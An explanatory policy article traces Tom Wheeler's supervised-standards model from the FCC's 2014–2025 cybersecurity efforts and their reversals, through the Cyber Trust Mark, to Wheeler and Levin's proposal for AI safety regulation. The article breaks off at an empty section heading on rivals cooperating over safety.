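# Tom Wheeler's supervised-standards model, from network cybersecurity to AI safety

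## What did the FCC under Tom Wheeler do about cybersecurity, and what became of it?

Supervised standards are rules that an industry writes together with government and civil society, in a process that a regulator starts, oversees and enforces. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and his former colleague David Simpson proposed them in 2022 for mobile network security. In 2024 Wheeler and Blair Levin, another former FCC official, proposed them for the safety of artificial intelligence. The term is shorthand for the "supervised process" described in *5G Is Smart, Now Let's Make It Secure* (Wheeler and Simpson, 2022). The idea grew out of Wheeler and Simpson's attempt to address cybersecurity while at the FCC, and out of how that attempt ended.

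Wheeler came to the FCC from the industries it regulates. According to *Tom Wheeler*, Brookings' biography of its visiting fellow, he had run the main cable and wireless trade associations and helped start several communications businesses. He chaired the FCC from November 2013 to January 2017.

Simpson, a retired US Navy rear admiral, headed the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau in those years. The bureau deals with emergency calls, network outages and network security. Simpson later became a professor at Virginia Tech's business school.

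The FCC is the independent US agency that regulates communications networks. At full strength it has five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and the president picks the chairman. Control of the agency therefore usually changes when the party in the White House does. In 2017 and again in 2025, a new Republican majority undid its predecessor's work on cybersecurity.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between a voluntary code and an enforceable standard. Both may contain the same instruction, such as changing a router's factory password. A company can ignore a voluntary code without legal penalty, but under an enforceable standard a regulator can ask for proof of compliance and punish a company that has none. The leading voluntary code is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, published in February 2014 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the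 Commerce Department. It groups security work under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and lets each organisation decide how to do the work. Wheeler (2014), in *Statement from FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler on the Cybersecurity Framework*, called it "a significant first step".

### Industry first

Wheeler set out his own approach in a speech at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, on June 12, 2014 (*Remarks of FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler American Enterprise Institute*). He described a "new regulatory paradigm" in which the FCC "relies on industry and the market first" and keeps other options available in case that fails. He named Simpson to lead the work. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that companies would assess their own risks and close the gaps they found, and that the FCC was building a tool for this, modeled on the NIST Framework.

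The offer was conditional on industry's effort being "more measurably effective than blindly trusting the market or voluntary best practices", in words that FedScoop quoted. Wheeler admitted that companies might need time to get used to the openness this required, but warned that if the effort did not work, "we must be ready with alternatives". Next TV's *Wheeler: Industry Should Take Lead On Cybersecurity* reported this warning, along with his hope that nobody would write the headline "FCC wants to regulate cyber". *What to Watch For With The FCC's New Cybersecurity Initiative*, by lawyers at Kelley Drye, described the agency's role as that of a monitor and backstop, which seems a fair reading.

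Comcast, the largest cable company, signalled its agreement the same day and said it was already working hard to protect its network, according to the Benton Institute's *Comcast Supports FCC Chairman Wheeler's New Cybersecurity 'Paradigm'* (2014). But many companies wanted the government to promote the NIST Framework and see how well it worked before considering anything further, and legislators questioned the FCC's intentions, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Wades into Cybersecurity*. Wheeler and Simpson recall that the FCC went ahead with the plan over the Republican commissioners' objections.

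The FCC asked the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), an advisory body made up largely of industry members, to adapt the NIST Framework for communications companies. Companies can choose whether to follow the practices CSRIC recommends. Its March 2015 report adapted the Framework and included separate guidance for small carriers with little money or staff for security. The report also proposed that companies meet periodically with the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security to give assurance that they were managing their risks. The meetings would take place under a 2002 law that protects infrastructure information companies share voluntarily. The FCC endorsed the proposal, and a presidential commission then recommended similar meetings for every industry. In a talk covered by Inside Cybersecurity in *CSRIC proposal seen as basis for cyber commission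 recommendation on confidential meetings*, a former FCC cybersecurity counsel called the FCC-backed plan the "DNA" of that recommendation.

A technologist from a civil-society group who sat on CSRIC told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, that he could not recall the council making a substantive impact while he took part, which he attributed largely to industry's influence. Wheeler told POGO that he had used the council to inform the FCC's early oversight of cybersecurity, and the 2015 report did lead to voluntary commitments from telecom companies. Both accounts can be true, because CSRIC could produce a competent document and still leave the FCC with no way of knowing which companies followed it.

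### From advice to assurance

Wheeler tried to close that gap next. According to a second Next TV report, *Wheeler: Networks Must Take Cybersecurity Lead*, he told the RSA security conference in San Francisco that companies would have to show the FCC that their approach worked, and would need more than glossy PowerPoints. In 2016 the FCC asked carriers for assurances that they were using the NIST practices, and the carriers pushed back. That account is a single sentence from Wheeler and Simpson, who are hardly neutral. They suggest that companies feared exposing weaknesses they had found in their own networks.

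To address that fear, the FCC had drafted a declaratory ruling (a formal statement of how the agency reads the law) that would have kept the meetings confidential and shielded them from the agency's own enforcement staff. Simpson (2017) describes the draft in *Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, a white paper from his bureau. It was still pending before the commissioners when the white paper came out, two days before the end of Wheeler's term. The formal meetings had not begun either, nearly two years after an industry-heavy council had proposed them. Simpson wrote that the bureau was "preparing to launch" them.

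The FCC went further on new networks. In July 2016, when it opened high-frequency spectrum for 5G mobile networks, it adopted a rule requiring licensees to file a general statement of their network security plans before starting service. The rule was legally binding but light, since licensees had to describe their security without having to meet any set level. A wide range of providers and trade associations still asked the FCC to rescind it, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC Dives into Cybersecurity for Next Generation Wireless IoT Networks* (2016).

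Then, in late 2016, attackers used insecure household devices to disrupt internet services on a large scale, and Senator Mark Warner pressed the FCC on the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning cameras, sensors and other everyday devices that connect to networks. Accounts of Wheeler's reply that December differed. CyberScoop reported in *FCC looks to tackle IoT cybersecurity through 5G regulation* that he was abandoning a plan to set device security standards through the FCC's power over wireless equipment. Wiley's lawyers stressed in *IoT Security* that he still wanted "appropriate regulatory oversight" and had attached a programme that included possible security certification and consumer labels. Both accounts are probably right, in that he had run out of time to make rules himself and was leaving a plan for someone else.

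The bureau did issue a notice of inquiry into 5G security on December 16, 2016, which gathered information but imposed no requirements. The notice contained 130 questions on topics including encryption, remote software updates and defence against attacks that flood a network with traffic. One question was who should be responsible for a device's security when six or seven companies may have helped make, program, sell and connect it.

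The timing was poor because Donald Trump had won the election in November and the Republican chairs of the relevant congressional committees had already asked Wheeler to stop work on controversial matters. The two Republican commissioners, Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, said publicly that they hoped he would comply.

Wheeler's FCC made its final statement on cybersecurity in a white paper of January 18, 2017. In it, Simpson accepted that "prescriptive regulations could never hope to keep pace" with the threat. But he held that carriers left to the market will spend too little on security, because part of the benefit goes to other people. He therefore proposed to start with voluntary measures and reserve rules for the risk that remained. He wanted CSRIC to write practices for 5G and connected devices, the commissioners to adopt the draft ruling on confidential meetings, and carriers to report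 serious cyber incidents even when service stayed up. If voluntary measures on devices fell short, the FCC could change the certification that equipment needs before sale.

### The case against, and Wheeler's answer

The most basic objection was that the FCC lacked the authority to act. O'Rielly argued in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that the agency "lacks authority to adopt data security rules for any type of provider". He pointed out that the Communications Act never mentions data security and that other statutes on the subject give the FCC no role. He accused Wheeler's commission of trying to "freelance". Law360's *AT&T Denies FCC Role On Cybersecurity* reported that AT&T also disputed the white paper's claim that the agency had a role in cybersecurity.

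Wheeler's side answered that the FCC's existing powers covered security. Simpson wrote that Congress had charged the FCC with the safety and resilience of communications networks, and that it controlled the use of radio spectrum and the connections between commercial networks. He also relied on the FCC's 2015 open internet rules, which a federal appeals court had upheld the year before. In his reading, those rules made internet providers responsible for dealing with traffic that harms the network. The argument was respectable but indirect, since it inferred a security power from general mandates and from rules that the incoming majority disliked.

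The carriers' other complaints were about method. Wiley's lawyers argued that US cybersecurity policy had grown out of partnerships, voluntary standards and shared information, and that "static and potentially counterproductive rules" would suit a fast-changing market poorly. (The firm later represented the carriers' trade associations before the FCC.) Wheeler conceded much of this. He and Simpson write that the agency's procedures were "too rigid and bureaucratic", and that as officials they had struggled with laws that made formal rulemaking slow and anything short of it weak. But unlike the carriers, they would keep the obligation and change how the rules are written, because a carrier that spends money on security gains little if the network it connects to does not.

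### The 2017 reversal

Pai became chairman in January 2017. On February 3 the acting head of Simpson's old bureau signed two short orders. One, *Fifth Generation Wireless Network and Device Security* (FCC, 2017), ended the 5G inquiry eleven days after its questions had appeared in the Federal Register. She noted that the commissioners had asked for an inquiry by October 31 and that the bureau had "purported" to supply one in December. The other, *Public Safety & Homeland Security Bureau White Paper on Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (FCC, 2017), retracted the white paper along with all its guidance and conclusions. Neither order contains an argument about network security. Pai's public explanation was that the outgoing administration had put out a series of "controversial" documents in its last days (Weber, 2017, *FCC Chairman Pai withdraws 'midnight' rules including 5G security inquiry*).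 Later that year the new majority also suspended data security rules for broadband providers that Wheeler's FCC had adopted in 2016; O'Rielly's statement on authority comes from that vote.

By then, only the opening stages of the supervised model had been in force. The FCC had identified a problem and convened an industry-dominated body, CSRIC, which wrote practices for the sector. But carriers never came under a general duty to follow those practices, and the FCC never had a routine way to check whether they did. The FCC came closest to completing the model in a neighbouring field, the reliability of emergency 911 calls. In December 2013, a month after Wheeler took office, it found that companies were not adopting the recommended practices for keeping those calls working, and ordered them to certify each year that they followed specified practices or reasonable alternatives. This turned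 a voluntary code into an enforceable standard, but only for reliability, and in 2017 Simpson was still recommending that the FCC consider extending it to cyber risks.

The FCC kept some role in cybersecurity after 2017. About two years later, a telecommunications lawyer described it to Inside Cybersecurity as "an expert adviser agency rather than a lead agency", and people in the field thought joint work between carriers and government was going well (*Insiders: Telecom cyber efforts affected, not derailed, by FCC withdrawal from policy space*). Wheeler called his old agency "AWOL", according to Law360's *Ex-Chair Laments Trump's FCC As 'AWOL' On Cybersecurity*.

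His best evidence for that charge dates from 2020. The 5G standard includes more security tools than 4G did, such as wider encryption and better protection for roaming customers, but a carrier can run a 5G network without turning on all of them. The FCC asked CSRIC what to do about this. Wheeler and Simpson, both critics of that FCC, say the council advised letting each company decide which protections to use, and the FCC accepted the advice. If their account is accurate, the FCC followed the recommendation of an industry-dominated body and required nothing, which is the outcome their later proposal is meant to prevent.

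### Salt Typhoon and the 2025 ruling

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-sponsored hacking group, had broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies as part of an espionage campaign across dozens of countries. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) acknowledges that the hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

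The FCC, by then led by the Democrat Jessica Rosenworcel, responded on January 15, 2025, five days before another change of administration. It issued a declaratory ruling on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 statute that requires carriers to make lawful wiretaps possible. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that interception "within its switching premises" happens only with lawful authorisation. The commissioners reasoned that carriers must therefore prevent all unauthorised interception, including by foreign hackers. They concluded that a carrier needs basic protections throughout the company, because an intruder can enter through an office computer or a supplier and reach the switches from there. They named access limits by job role, strong passwords in place of factory ones, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and prompt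 repair of known flaws.

The ruling took effect immediately. Alongside the ruling, the FCC proposed rules that would require a much wider group, from broadcasters to satellite operators, to write and carry out plans for managing cyber risk.

In February the trade association USTelecom and two others that Wheeler had once led, CTIA for wireless and NCTA for cable, asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. They called its requirements "onerous and vague", as Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Groups Ask FCC to Rescind Certain Cybersecurity Regulations* reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, defended the ruling. On November 20, 2025 the FCC, now under Brendan Carr, voted 2–1 to rescind it and to drop the proposed rules.

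The majority argued that Section 105 covers only switching premises, but the ruling had applied it to entire companies. It also argued that courts have mostly held that "interception" means capturing messages in transit, while the protections on the list also cover stored data. Its third legal objection was that the FCC can enforce CALEA duties only after turning them into rules through public notice and comment, which the previous commission had skipped. On policy, the majority objected that one vague standard for every carrier, whatever its size or risk, gave no guidance on which weaknesses to fix first. Carr added that intelligence officials had told him before the January vote that such regulation would be counterproductive and would deter cooperation.

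In place of the ruling, the FCC pointed to carriers' voluntary commitments to patch faster, tighten access controls, hunt for intruders and share more information about threats. The trade associations welcomed the result in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying it preserved the "agility" that companies need.

Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, supported collaboration but not as a substitute for mandatory requirements. "Handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers," she wrote. She argued that section 105 does place a security duty on carriers, and that if the commission was worried that the ruling was vague or rushed, it should have improved it through public comment. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to do that, but the majority declined.

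The majority has the stronger argument on procedure, and its reading of "switching premises" is at least closer to the words of the statute. Its claim that the ruling did not fit the threat is harder to accept, because the hackers got in through known flaws and repairing known flaws was on the January list. The carriers said they were now doing this too, so the two sides disagreed less about good practice than about whether anyone could require it. The FCC's evidence that the voluntary approach was working came chiefly from a letter by the trade associations' own lawyers, and the FCC's order attributes the extra steps only to "some carriers".

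US carriers had a general security duty on paper for ten months, though the FCC now says it could never have enforced it. The commissioners wrote the ruling themselves, without involving industry or civil society and without public comment, so it was not an example of Wheeler's model. Carr's FCC still uses some binding rules. In August 2025, it required companies that operate undersea cables to adopt and carry out plans for managing cyber risk. It published notice of the CALEA repeal in the Federal Register on December 15, 2025, and there is no known later move by the agency to set general security duties for carriers.

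## How would industry write security standards under a regulator's supervision?

Wheeler and Simpson developed their model in two reports for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Why 5G Requires New Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2019) argues for new duties for companies and a new role for regulators. The 2022 report on 5G adds a procedure for writing standards. Both start from an economic argument in the white paper that the FCC withdrew in 2017.

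### Why carriers spend too little

A carrier deciding how much to spend on security considers its own potential losses but has little reason to count those of its customers or other networks. It therefore spends less than would be best for society. Simpson calls the danger that remains "residual risk". Customers can do little about it, because many have few providers to choose from and no good way to check a provider's security claims. A carrier that skimps on security can also charge less and take business from one that does not. In 2018 President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers also warned that private companies were underinvesting in cybersecurity, so the diagnosis is shared outside Wheeler's party.

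The other half of the argument is that one carrier's weak security can expose the rest. Because networks connect to one another, an intruder who gets into a careless carrier's network may be able to reach a careful carrier's network from there. The careful carrier has then paid for protection it does not get, which discourages every carrier from paying. If one carrier's neglect can undo the work of the rest, all of them have to meet some minimum, including rural providers with fewer than ten employees and no security officer. A subsidy might be enough if the only problem were that some of the benefit of a carrier's security spending goes to others.

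A carrier can treat its neighbours' traffic as suspect and check it, an approach called zero trust. Wheeler and Simpson recommend this but consider it insufficient, partly because one network's identity checks often rely on information from another. That seems right, though it suggests that one carrier's neglect weakens the others' defences without always making them useless.

### The Buick wheel

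Wheeler and Simpson base their model on the common-law duty of care, which requires anyone who supplies a good or service to anticipate and reduce the harm it may do. Their example is a lawsuit over a car wheel that failed. The courts held the Buick Motor Company liable even though it had only assembled the car and had not made the wheel. Neither the driver nor the local dealer had any real insight into, or control over, the manufacturing or the supply of parts, but Buick did.

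They think a 5G operator is in Buick's position. Older mobile networks ran on equipment from a handful of suppliers, while a 5G network does much of the same work in software, which may come from many companies and run on a cloud provider's computers. That software has its own long supply chain. The average modern application depends on 128 open-source components, according to one analysis they cite. They would therefore hold the operator responsible for the whole network, since it chooses and combines the parts, rather than have a regulator pursue every supplier.

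The Buick comparison helps show who should be responsible, but is less helpful on what that company must do. Buick could inspect a wheel before fitting it, and nobody was trying to break it afterwards, whereas an operator's software changes with every update and hostile governments look for flaws in it. Under the common law, courts also usually decide whether a company took enough care only after something has gone wrong. Wheeler and Simpson want the standards to define enough care beforehand, so that companies know what they have to do.

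### Four steps

Under the 2022 procedure, the agency first names a specific problem and sets a timetable for solving it. If the participants fail to reach an acceptable result, the agency may act alone. The model relies heavily on this threat. A company that wants no rule could otherwise get its way by stalling, but here it risks a rule it had no part in writing. CSRIC, the FCC's advisory council, faced no such pressure in 2020 when it advised letting each carrier choose its own 5G protections.

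Next, the agency issues its own detailed report on the problem and suggests remedies. The drafters must then respond to the regulator's account of the risk and cannot define the problem in a way that excludes it. Wheeler and Simpson also recommend regular stress tests, an idea from bank regulation, to find missing or misconfigured protections. This process depends on the agency having enough engineers and data to understand the problem.

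Qualified experts from industry, government and civil society then draft the standard. The government's experts are supposed to focus on the harms that market forces leave unaddressed. The report does not explain how the agency would choose the experts or how they would vote, which is a serious gap. CSRIC also had civil-society members, and at least one saw little sign that the council made a difference.

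Finally, the agency ratifies or amends the draft and enforces the result on its own initiative. It would not punish a company because an attacker "got through strong defenses the agency was aware of". It would penalize companies that ignored warning signs and failed to put the agreed practices in place. Judging companies by their conduct is sensible, since even a careful company can be breached by a capable government's hackers, and a penalty for every breach would give companies a reason to hide them.

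Wheeler and Simpson want one agency in charge and argue that only the FCC has the necessary authority over commercial networks. NIST writes good guidance but cannot enforce it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure, cannot order commercial networks to meet its expectations either.

They are less clear about how detailed the standards should be. They point to a Defense Department programme for contractors with 259 requirements, 244 of which an outside inspector must check. They think it shows that companies can comply with government standards and that letting companies vouch for themselves was not enough. Yet they do not want a "checklist", only an "enumerative description" of good practice backed by enforcement. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because a company facing penalties will want to know exactly which practices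 are required.

Wheeler and Simpson blame "industrial-era procedural laws" for the slowness of FCC rulemaking, but the last step of their own model would probably be subject to the same laws. An agency that wants to bind companies normally has to publish a proposal and take comments, which the FCC did not do for its 2025 ruling. The process might go faster for a draft that the main parties have already agreed on, but it would still be required.

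### From rewards to requirements

The 2019 report does not include the four steps, and its proposal is milder. In it, Wheeler and Simpson proposed a "rewards-based (as opposed to penalty-driven)" duty of care. Congress would set a standard of expected performance, and companies that met it would be rewarded, perhaps with money or lighter regulation. Government would keep a "standby stick" for companies that fell short. By 2022 they wanted "a common set of mandatory expectations" for all interconnected services, arguing that voluntary programmes had not been enough. The 2019 duty covers networks, device makers and app developers, while the 2022 version falls mainly on the networks.

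The proposal may change less in practice than it appears to on paper. When Wheeler and Simpson presented the second report in December 2022, Wheeler spoke of a "light touch expectation". Simpson said that regulators should talk regularly with companies and step up regulation only after several meetings had shown that nobody would take responsibility for a risk. This is hard to reconcile with mandatory expectations for everyone. Perhaps they meant that regulators would require a minimum set of well-understood protections, but would start with talks on newer risks that no single company is clearly responsible for.

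The 2022 report also proposes a Protect America's Networks Fund, which would help carriers pay the extra cost of meeting the standards, much as the FCC's Universal Service Fund subsidises phone and internet service in places that are expensive to reach. A fee on phone bills pays for the existing fund, and the fee per line has risen as the number of lines has fallen. Wheeler and Simpson note proposals to make large users of the networks, such as Amazon and Netflix, contribute as well. They do not estimate what the new fund would cost.

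There is a precedent in a $42 billion federal broadband programme, which requires the companies it funds to have a security plan based on the NIST Framework and pays for it during the four years of the grant. By contrast, Congress gave small carriers roughly $1.8 billion to replace equipment from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei without requiring them to set up a good security programme in return.

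The best defence of paying companies to meet a duty they already owe is that much of the benefit goes to other networks and their customers. This is more convincing for a small rural carrier than for AT&T or Verizon, which can spread the cost over millions of bills. The payments may still seem odd, since Buick was not paid to check its wheels. Wheeler and Simpson also see a danger that carriers might pass their risk to the government or assume their duty ends when the funding does.

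### An insecure camera, as an illustration

In the 2016 attack that led Senator Warner to press the FCC, hackers used internet-connected security cameras and video recorders against Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to websites. The devices' owners were not the target and had little reason to notice. Wheeler and Simpson trace the weakness through the supply chain. Shoppers buying cheap devices did not think about security, so retailers did not prioritize it, manufacturers did not demand it in components, and chip makers left it out.

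Neither report takes such a camera through the four steps, so this example is invented. Suppose every camera of one model leaves the factory with the same password. The FCC announces that hijacked cameras endanger the networks and allows nine months for a solution. In its opening report, the FCC explains how attackers get in and suggests a unique password for each camera and security updates for a fixed period. Camera makers, retailers, carriers, security researchers and consumer groups then argue over how long a cheap camera should get updates. If they agree on two years, the FCC can ratify that or raise it to five. If they haven't agreed after nine months, the FCC can write the rule itself.

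Some time later, attackers hijack cameras from two manufacturers. One had followed the standard and shown the FCC its protections, but the attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw, so it pays no penalty. The other pays a penalty because it had ignored repeated warnings that it was still shipping cameras with the shared password.

The FCC would need a way to regulate camera makers, which are not carriers. Wheeler and Simpson suggest using equipment certification. A device that emits radio signals needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import it or market it in the US, and it must stay within interference limits to get that authorisation. Manufacturers do much of the certifying themselves under FCC rules, which keeps the cost down. Wheeler and Simpson proposed a similar check for security at the time of the Dyn attack and again in 2019.

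A device's security is less durable than its radio performance. A camera that stays within its interference limits today will probably do so next year, but someone may discover a serious security flaw in it a week after it passes certification. A useful certificate would have to expire and to cover the manufacturer's updates as well as the camera.

Their other proposal was a security label, which they compared to the nutrition label on food. A label would help shoppers who want a safer camera but cannot currently identify one. It would do less about an attack like the one on Dyn, which mostly harmed people who had never bought the cameras. Shoppers who do not bear that harm may reasonably buy a cheaper camera without a label.

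### The Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has since adopted a cybersecurity label for consumer devices, at least formally. The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the FCC set up the programme in March 2024. The FCC supervises private administrators, one of which leads the development of the standards and tests. The programme is much like Wheeler and Simpson's model, except that it is voluntary, so makers of insecure devices can decline to apply.

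Progress has been slow. The FCC conditionally approved 11 administrators, according to an FCC notice from January 2026, and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead them. Wheeler and Simpson had held up certification by UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, as an example in 2019. In June 2025 the agency paused the programme over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its test sites in China, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official under Biden, objected that the FCC could have required UL to do the testing outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). UL withdrew in December 2025. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as UL's replacement in a notice of April 13, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects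 ioXt Alliance* (2026).

The programme is moving again. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*. On October 27, 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how the label should work. Its questions cover the label's design, checks after sale, complaints and what to do when an administrator withdraws, according to Geller (2026) in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*.

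To deal with ageing certificates, the FCC has also proposed that manufacturers renew them every three years, and baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children might face more frequent checks (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). Comments are due by December 23.

The most important parts, the security requirements and the tests for them, "remain to be worked out", as lawyers at Wiley put it in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). They also point out that the FCC declined to give participants a safe harbour, or legal protection. A manufacturer that displays the mark could still be sued over a breach, and may worry that its own security claims will be used against it. Manufacturers therefore face no penalty for going without the label and have only a small incentive to adopt it. Ten years after the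 Dyn attack, it has yet to appear on a camera in shops.

### How far the mobile comparison goes

Wheeler and Simpson say that security standards should be written the way the mobile industry writes its technical ones. Since 1998 national standards organisations have worked together in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which produced the standards from 3G to 5G. Competing companies send engineers, who propose designs, look for consensus and eventually vote, and they have managed to agree on complicated rules this way. Since 4G they have updated the standard often to add functions and fix problems.

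But Wheeler and Simpson themselves describe 3GPP as an oligopoly. They write that votes often depend on which idea has the most supporters at a particular meeting, and that companies support one another's patents so that each can collect royalties. Seven companies own three quarters of the 5G patents. Studies they cite found that only 20% to 30% of the patents that companies declare essential to the standard are actually essential. A security body run this way would favour organisations that can afford to send a large team to every meeting, which few consumer groups can.

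The comparison has a more basic limit, which is that security standards need an enforcer, while the technical standards they are modeled on have mostly done without one. A phone that breaks the radio standard can't connect, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it without a regulator's involvement. But an insecure phone still connects, and a carrier that leaves 5G's optional protections switched off can still sell its service.

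Engineers can narrow the gap by making security a condition of connecting, for instance by having networks refuse any device that does not encrypt its traffic. Such conditions can only cover what a machine can check, which excludes whether another carrier's managers have been ignoring warnings. In 2016, Wheeler and Simpson similarly wanted to make 5G's entry into the United States depend on acceptable protections in the standard. In 2019, they suggested that the FCC and the Commerce Department attend 3GPP as observers.

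### Candour and punishment

Regulators usually learn about that kind of failing only if a company tells them. In 2019 Wheeler and Simpson therefore proposed regular, confidential meetings between regulators and the providers at greatest risk. The companies would discuss how well prepared they were, not just which attacks had succeeded, and regulators would not use the meetings "by themselves to discover enforcement violations". The FCC's unadopted draft ruling, as Simpson described it, seems to have offered companies fuller protection. The 2022 report also proposes regular contact but does not repeat the promise of confidentiality.

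It is hard for a regulator to encourage candour and also enforce its rules. Suppose a carrier admits in a meeting that it has known about a dangerous flaw for a year and has not repaired it. Under the 2022 report's proposals, ignoring a warning like this would be penalised. The next carrier will say less if the FCC uses the admission, but if the FCC can never act on what it hears, a carrier could avoid a penalty by admitting the flaw.

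The words "by themselves" allow a compromise. The FCC could protect what a carrier tells it but still act if it learned of the same flaw from a stress test, an incident report or an outside researcher. To make this credible, it would need to separate the staff who attend the meetings from the staff who bring cases. It would also need enough evidence from other sources, which is one reason Simpson's 2017 proposal for wider incident reporting mattered.

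The enforcement rule gives companies a reason to be open, because it spares those whose strong defences the agency already knew about. But it could also make enforcement harder. An agency that has heard a carrier's presentations for years without objecting will find it awkward to say after a breach that the defences were weak. Because the record is confidential, the civil-society experts who helped write the standard would have trouble finding out whether the FCC was enforcing it.

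## How did Wheeler apply the model to AI safety?

Wheeler turned to AI in June 2023, six months after he and Simpson presented their second report. ChatGPT had been out for seven months, and leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft were asking Congress to regulate their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate committee in May that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away.

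### Standards without licences

Wheeler liked the idea of an agency but not the licences. In *The three challenges of AI regulation*, written for Brookings, he compared a licence to a moat around a castle. A newcomer would have to persuade the licensing authority before it could compete for customers, and big companies have more political influence with that authority.

In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Wheeler drew on his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio spectrum. Broadcast licences originally came with expectations about fairness and diversity of voices, he writes, but the industry gradually got these weakened or removed, and licences meant to protect the public ended up protecting the companies that held them.

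He also doubted that licensing would work. Altman's plan would cover only the most powerful models, while anyone can download a smaller open-source model and alter it. Wheeler compared this to pirate radio. One station his FCC shut down was a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities, if they appear first in models that only a few companies can afford to train. Open-source models are also a problem for Wheeler's own plan, because holding an anonymous user to a standard would be just as hard as licensing one.

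Wheeler instead wanted standards for the effects of AI, applied to everyone who offers it. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because it included standards and a regulator. His favourite example of this approach from the FCC is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the interference Elmo could cause and left the design to the toymaker. But a radio signal is much easier to measure than discrimination or manipulation by a chatbot, so an AI regulator would have to rely far more on judgment.

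The industry already writes technical standards, which specify how its systems work. Wheeler thinks it also needs behavioural standards, which are agreed rules for how companies must act towards users, competitors and the public. His 2023 article adapts the 2022 cybersecurity procedure and adds a final step, in which an advisory group from industry, universities and civil society tracks the results and identifies new problems. He expected AI to keep changing in ways nobody could foresee, and he told the Lawfare podcast in May 2024 that government needs to have "the tools to deal with it" when the next change comes.

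### The 2024 proposal

Wheeler and Levin applied the model to AI safety in *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which Brookings published in July 2024. They start with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 set of principles whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican. They call such self-regulation commendable but too often insufficient, and find two faults in any voluntary safety code.

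Wheeler and Levin argue that a code is only as good as its weakest link, an idea they take from cybersecurity. AI companies do not depend on one another the way connected networks do, since a badly tested chatbot does not make a rival's chatbot less safe. The argument works better for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a weapon will look for the model with the fewest safeguards, so one lax developer can undo much of the others' care. Wheeler and Levin also warn of a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut corners to increase their profits and leave the rest of society to deal with the consequences.

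The other fault is that nobody can enforce a voluntary code.

They propose a safety model with three components to correct these faults. The first is a supervised process that identifies problems and brings together the affected companies and civil society to write standards. The participants would revise the standards as the technology changes, the way the mobile industry revises its own.

The second component is a market that rewards companies for exceeding the minimum. Wheeler and Levin borrow this from the Internet Security Alliance, a cybersecurity group that wanted incentives for "higher tiers of standards and practices". They do not say what the rewards would be. A government could, for instance, buy AI services only from companies in a higher tier. Without a reward, companies would have little commercial reason to do more than the minimum, especially on risks their customers cannot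 see.

The third is continuing oversight, which Wheeler and Levin sum up as "inspect what you expect". Companies would have to disclose enough for others to audit them, and would face penalties for unacceptable behaviour. Wheeler and Levin think neither government nor the companies can do this alone.

As in the cybersecurity reports, the legal foundation is the duty of care. Wheeler and Levin also point to professions in which breaking an agreed standard has consequences. When courts decide whether a doctor is liable, they consider whether the doctor followed medical standards, and engineers who violate their code of ethics can face discipline. They mention the industry bodies that regulate brokers and the electricity grid as well.

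### What changed from the cybersecurity plan

The two AI versions of the process differ from the 2022 plan, and from each other, in how much power the regulator has.

| | Cybersecurity, 2022 | AI, June 2023 | AI, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | FCC | New digital agency | None named |
| Regulator's own report on the problem | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for the drafters | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
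| If the drafters fail | Regulator may act alone | Not stated | Not stated |
| Drafters | Industry, government and civil society | Industry, government and civil society | Affected companies and civil society |
| Regulator's power over the draft | Ratify or amend | Approve or edit | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Penalties for ignoring warnings or agreed practices | By the agency | Audits and penalties |
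| Help with costs | Proposed fund | None | None |

The 2024 article is short, and Wheeler and Levin may have taken some of the procedure for granted. Five months earlier, Wheeler had still wanted an agency that could convene the drafters, approve their work and enforce it. But neither AI version lets the regulator write the rule alone if the drafters fail. An AI company that prefers no standard could therefore keep asking for more talks, and the 2024 proposal sets no deadline for finishing them.

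The compliance fund is easier to omit, since the largest AI developers can pay for their own safety tests. A start-up or a group of volunteers releasing an open-source model might still need help or a lighter standard.

In 2019, Wheeler and Simpson had already proposed rewarding companies that met the standard. Wheeler and Levin would reward those that exceeded it, which is an improvement because it avoids rewarding companies for doing what the law already requires. Their largest addition was an argument about antitrust law.

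### Why rivals fear cooperating on safety

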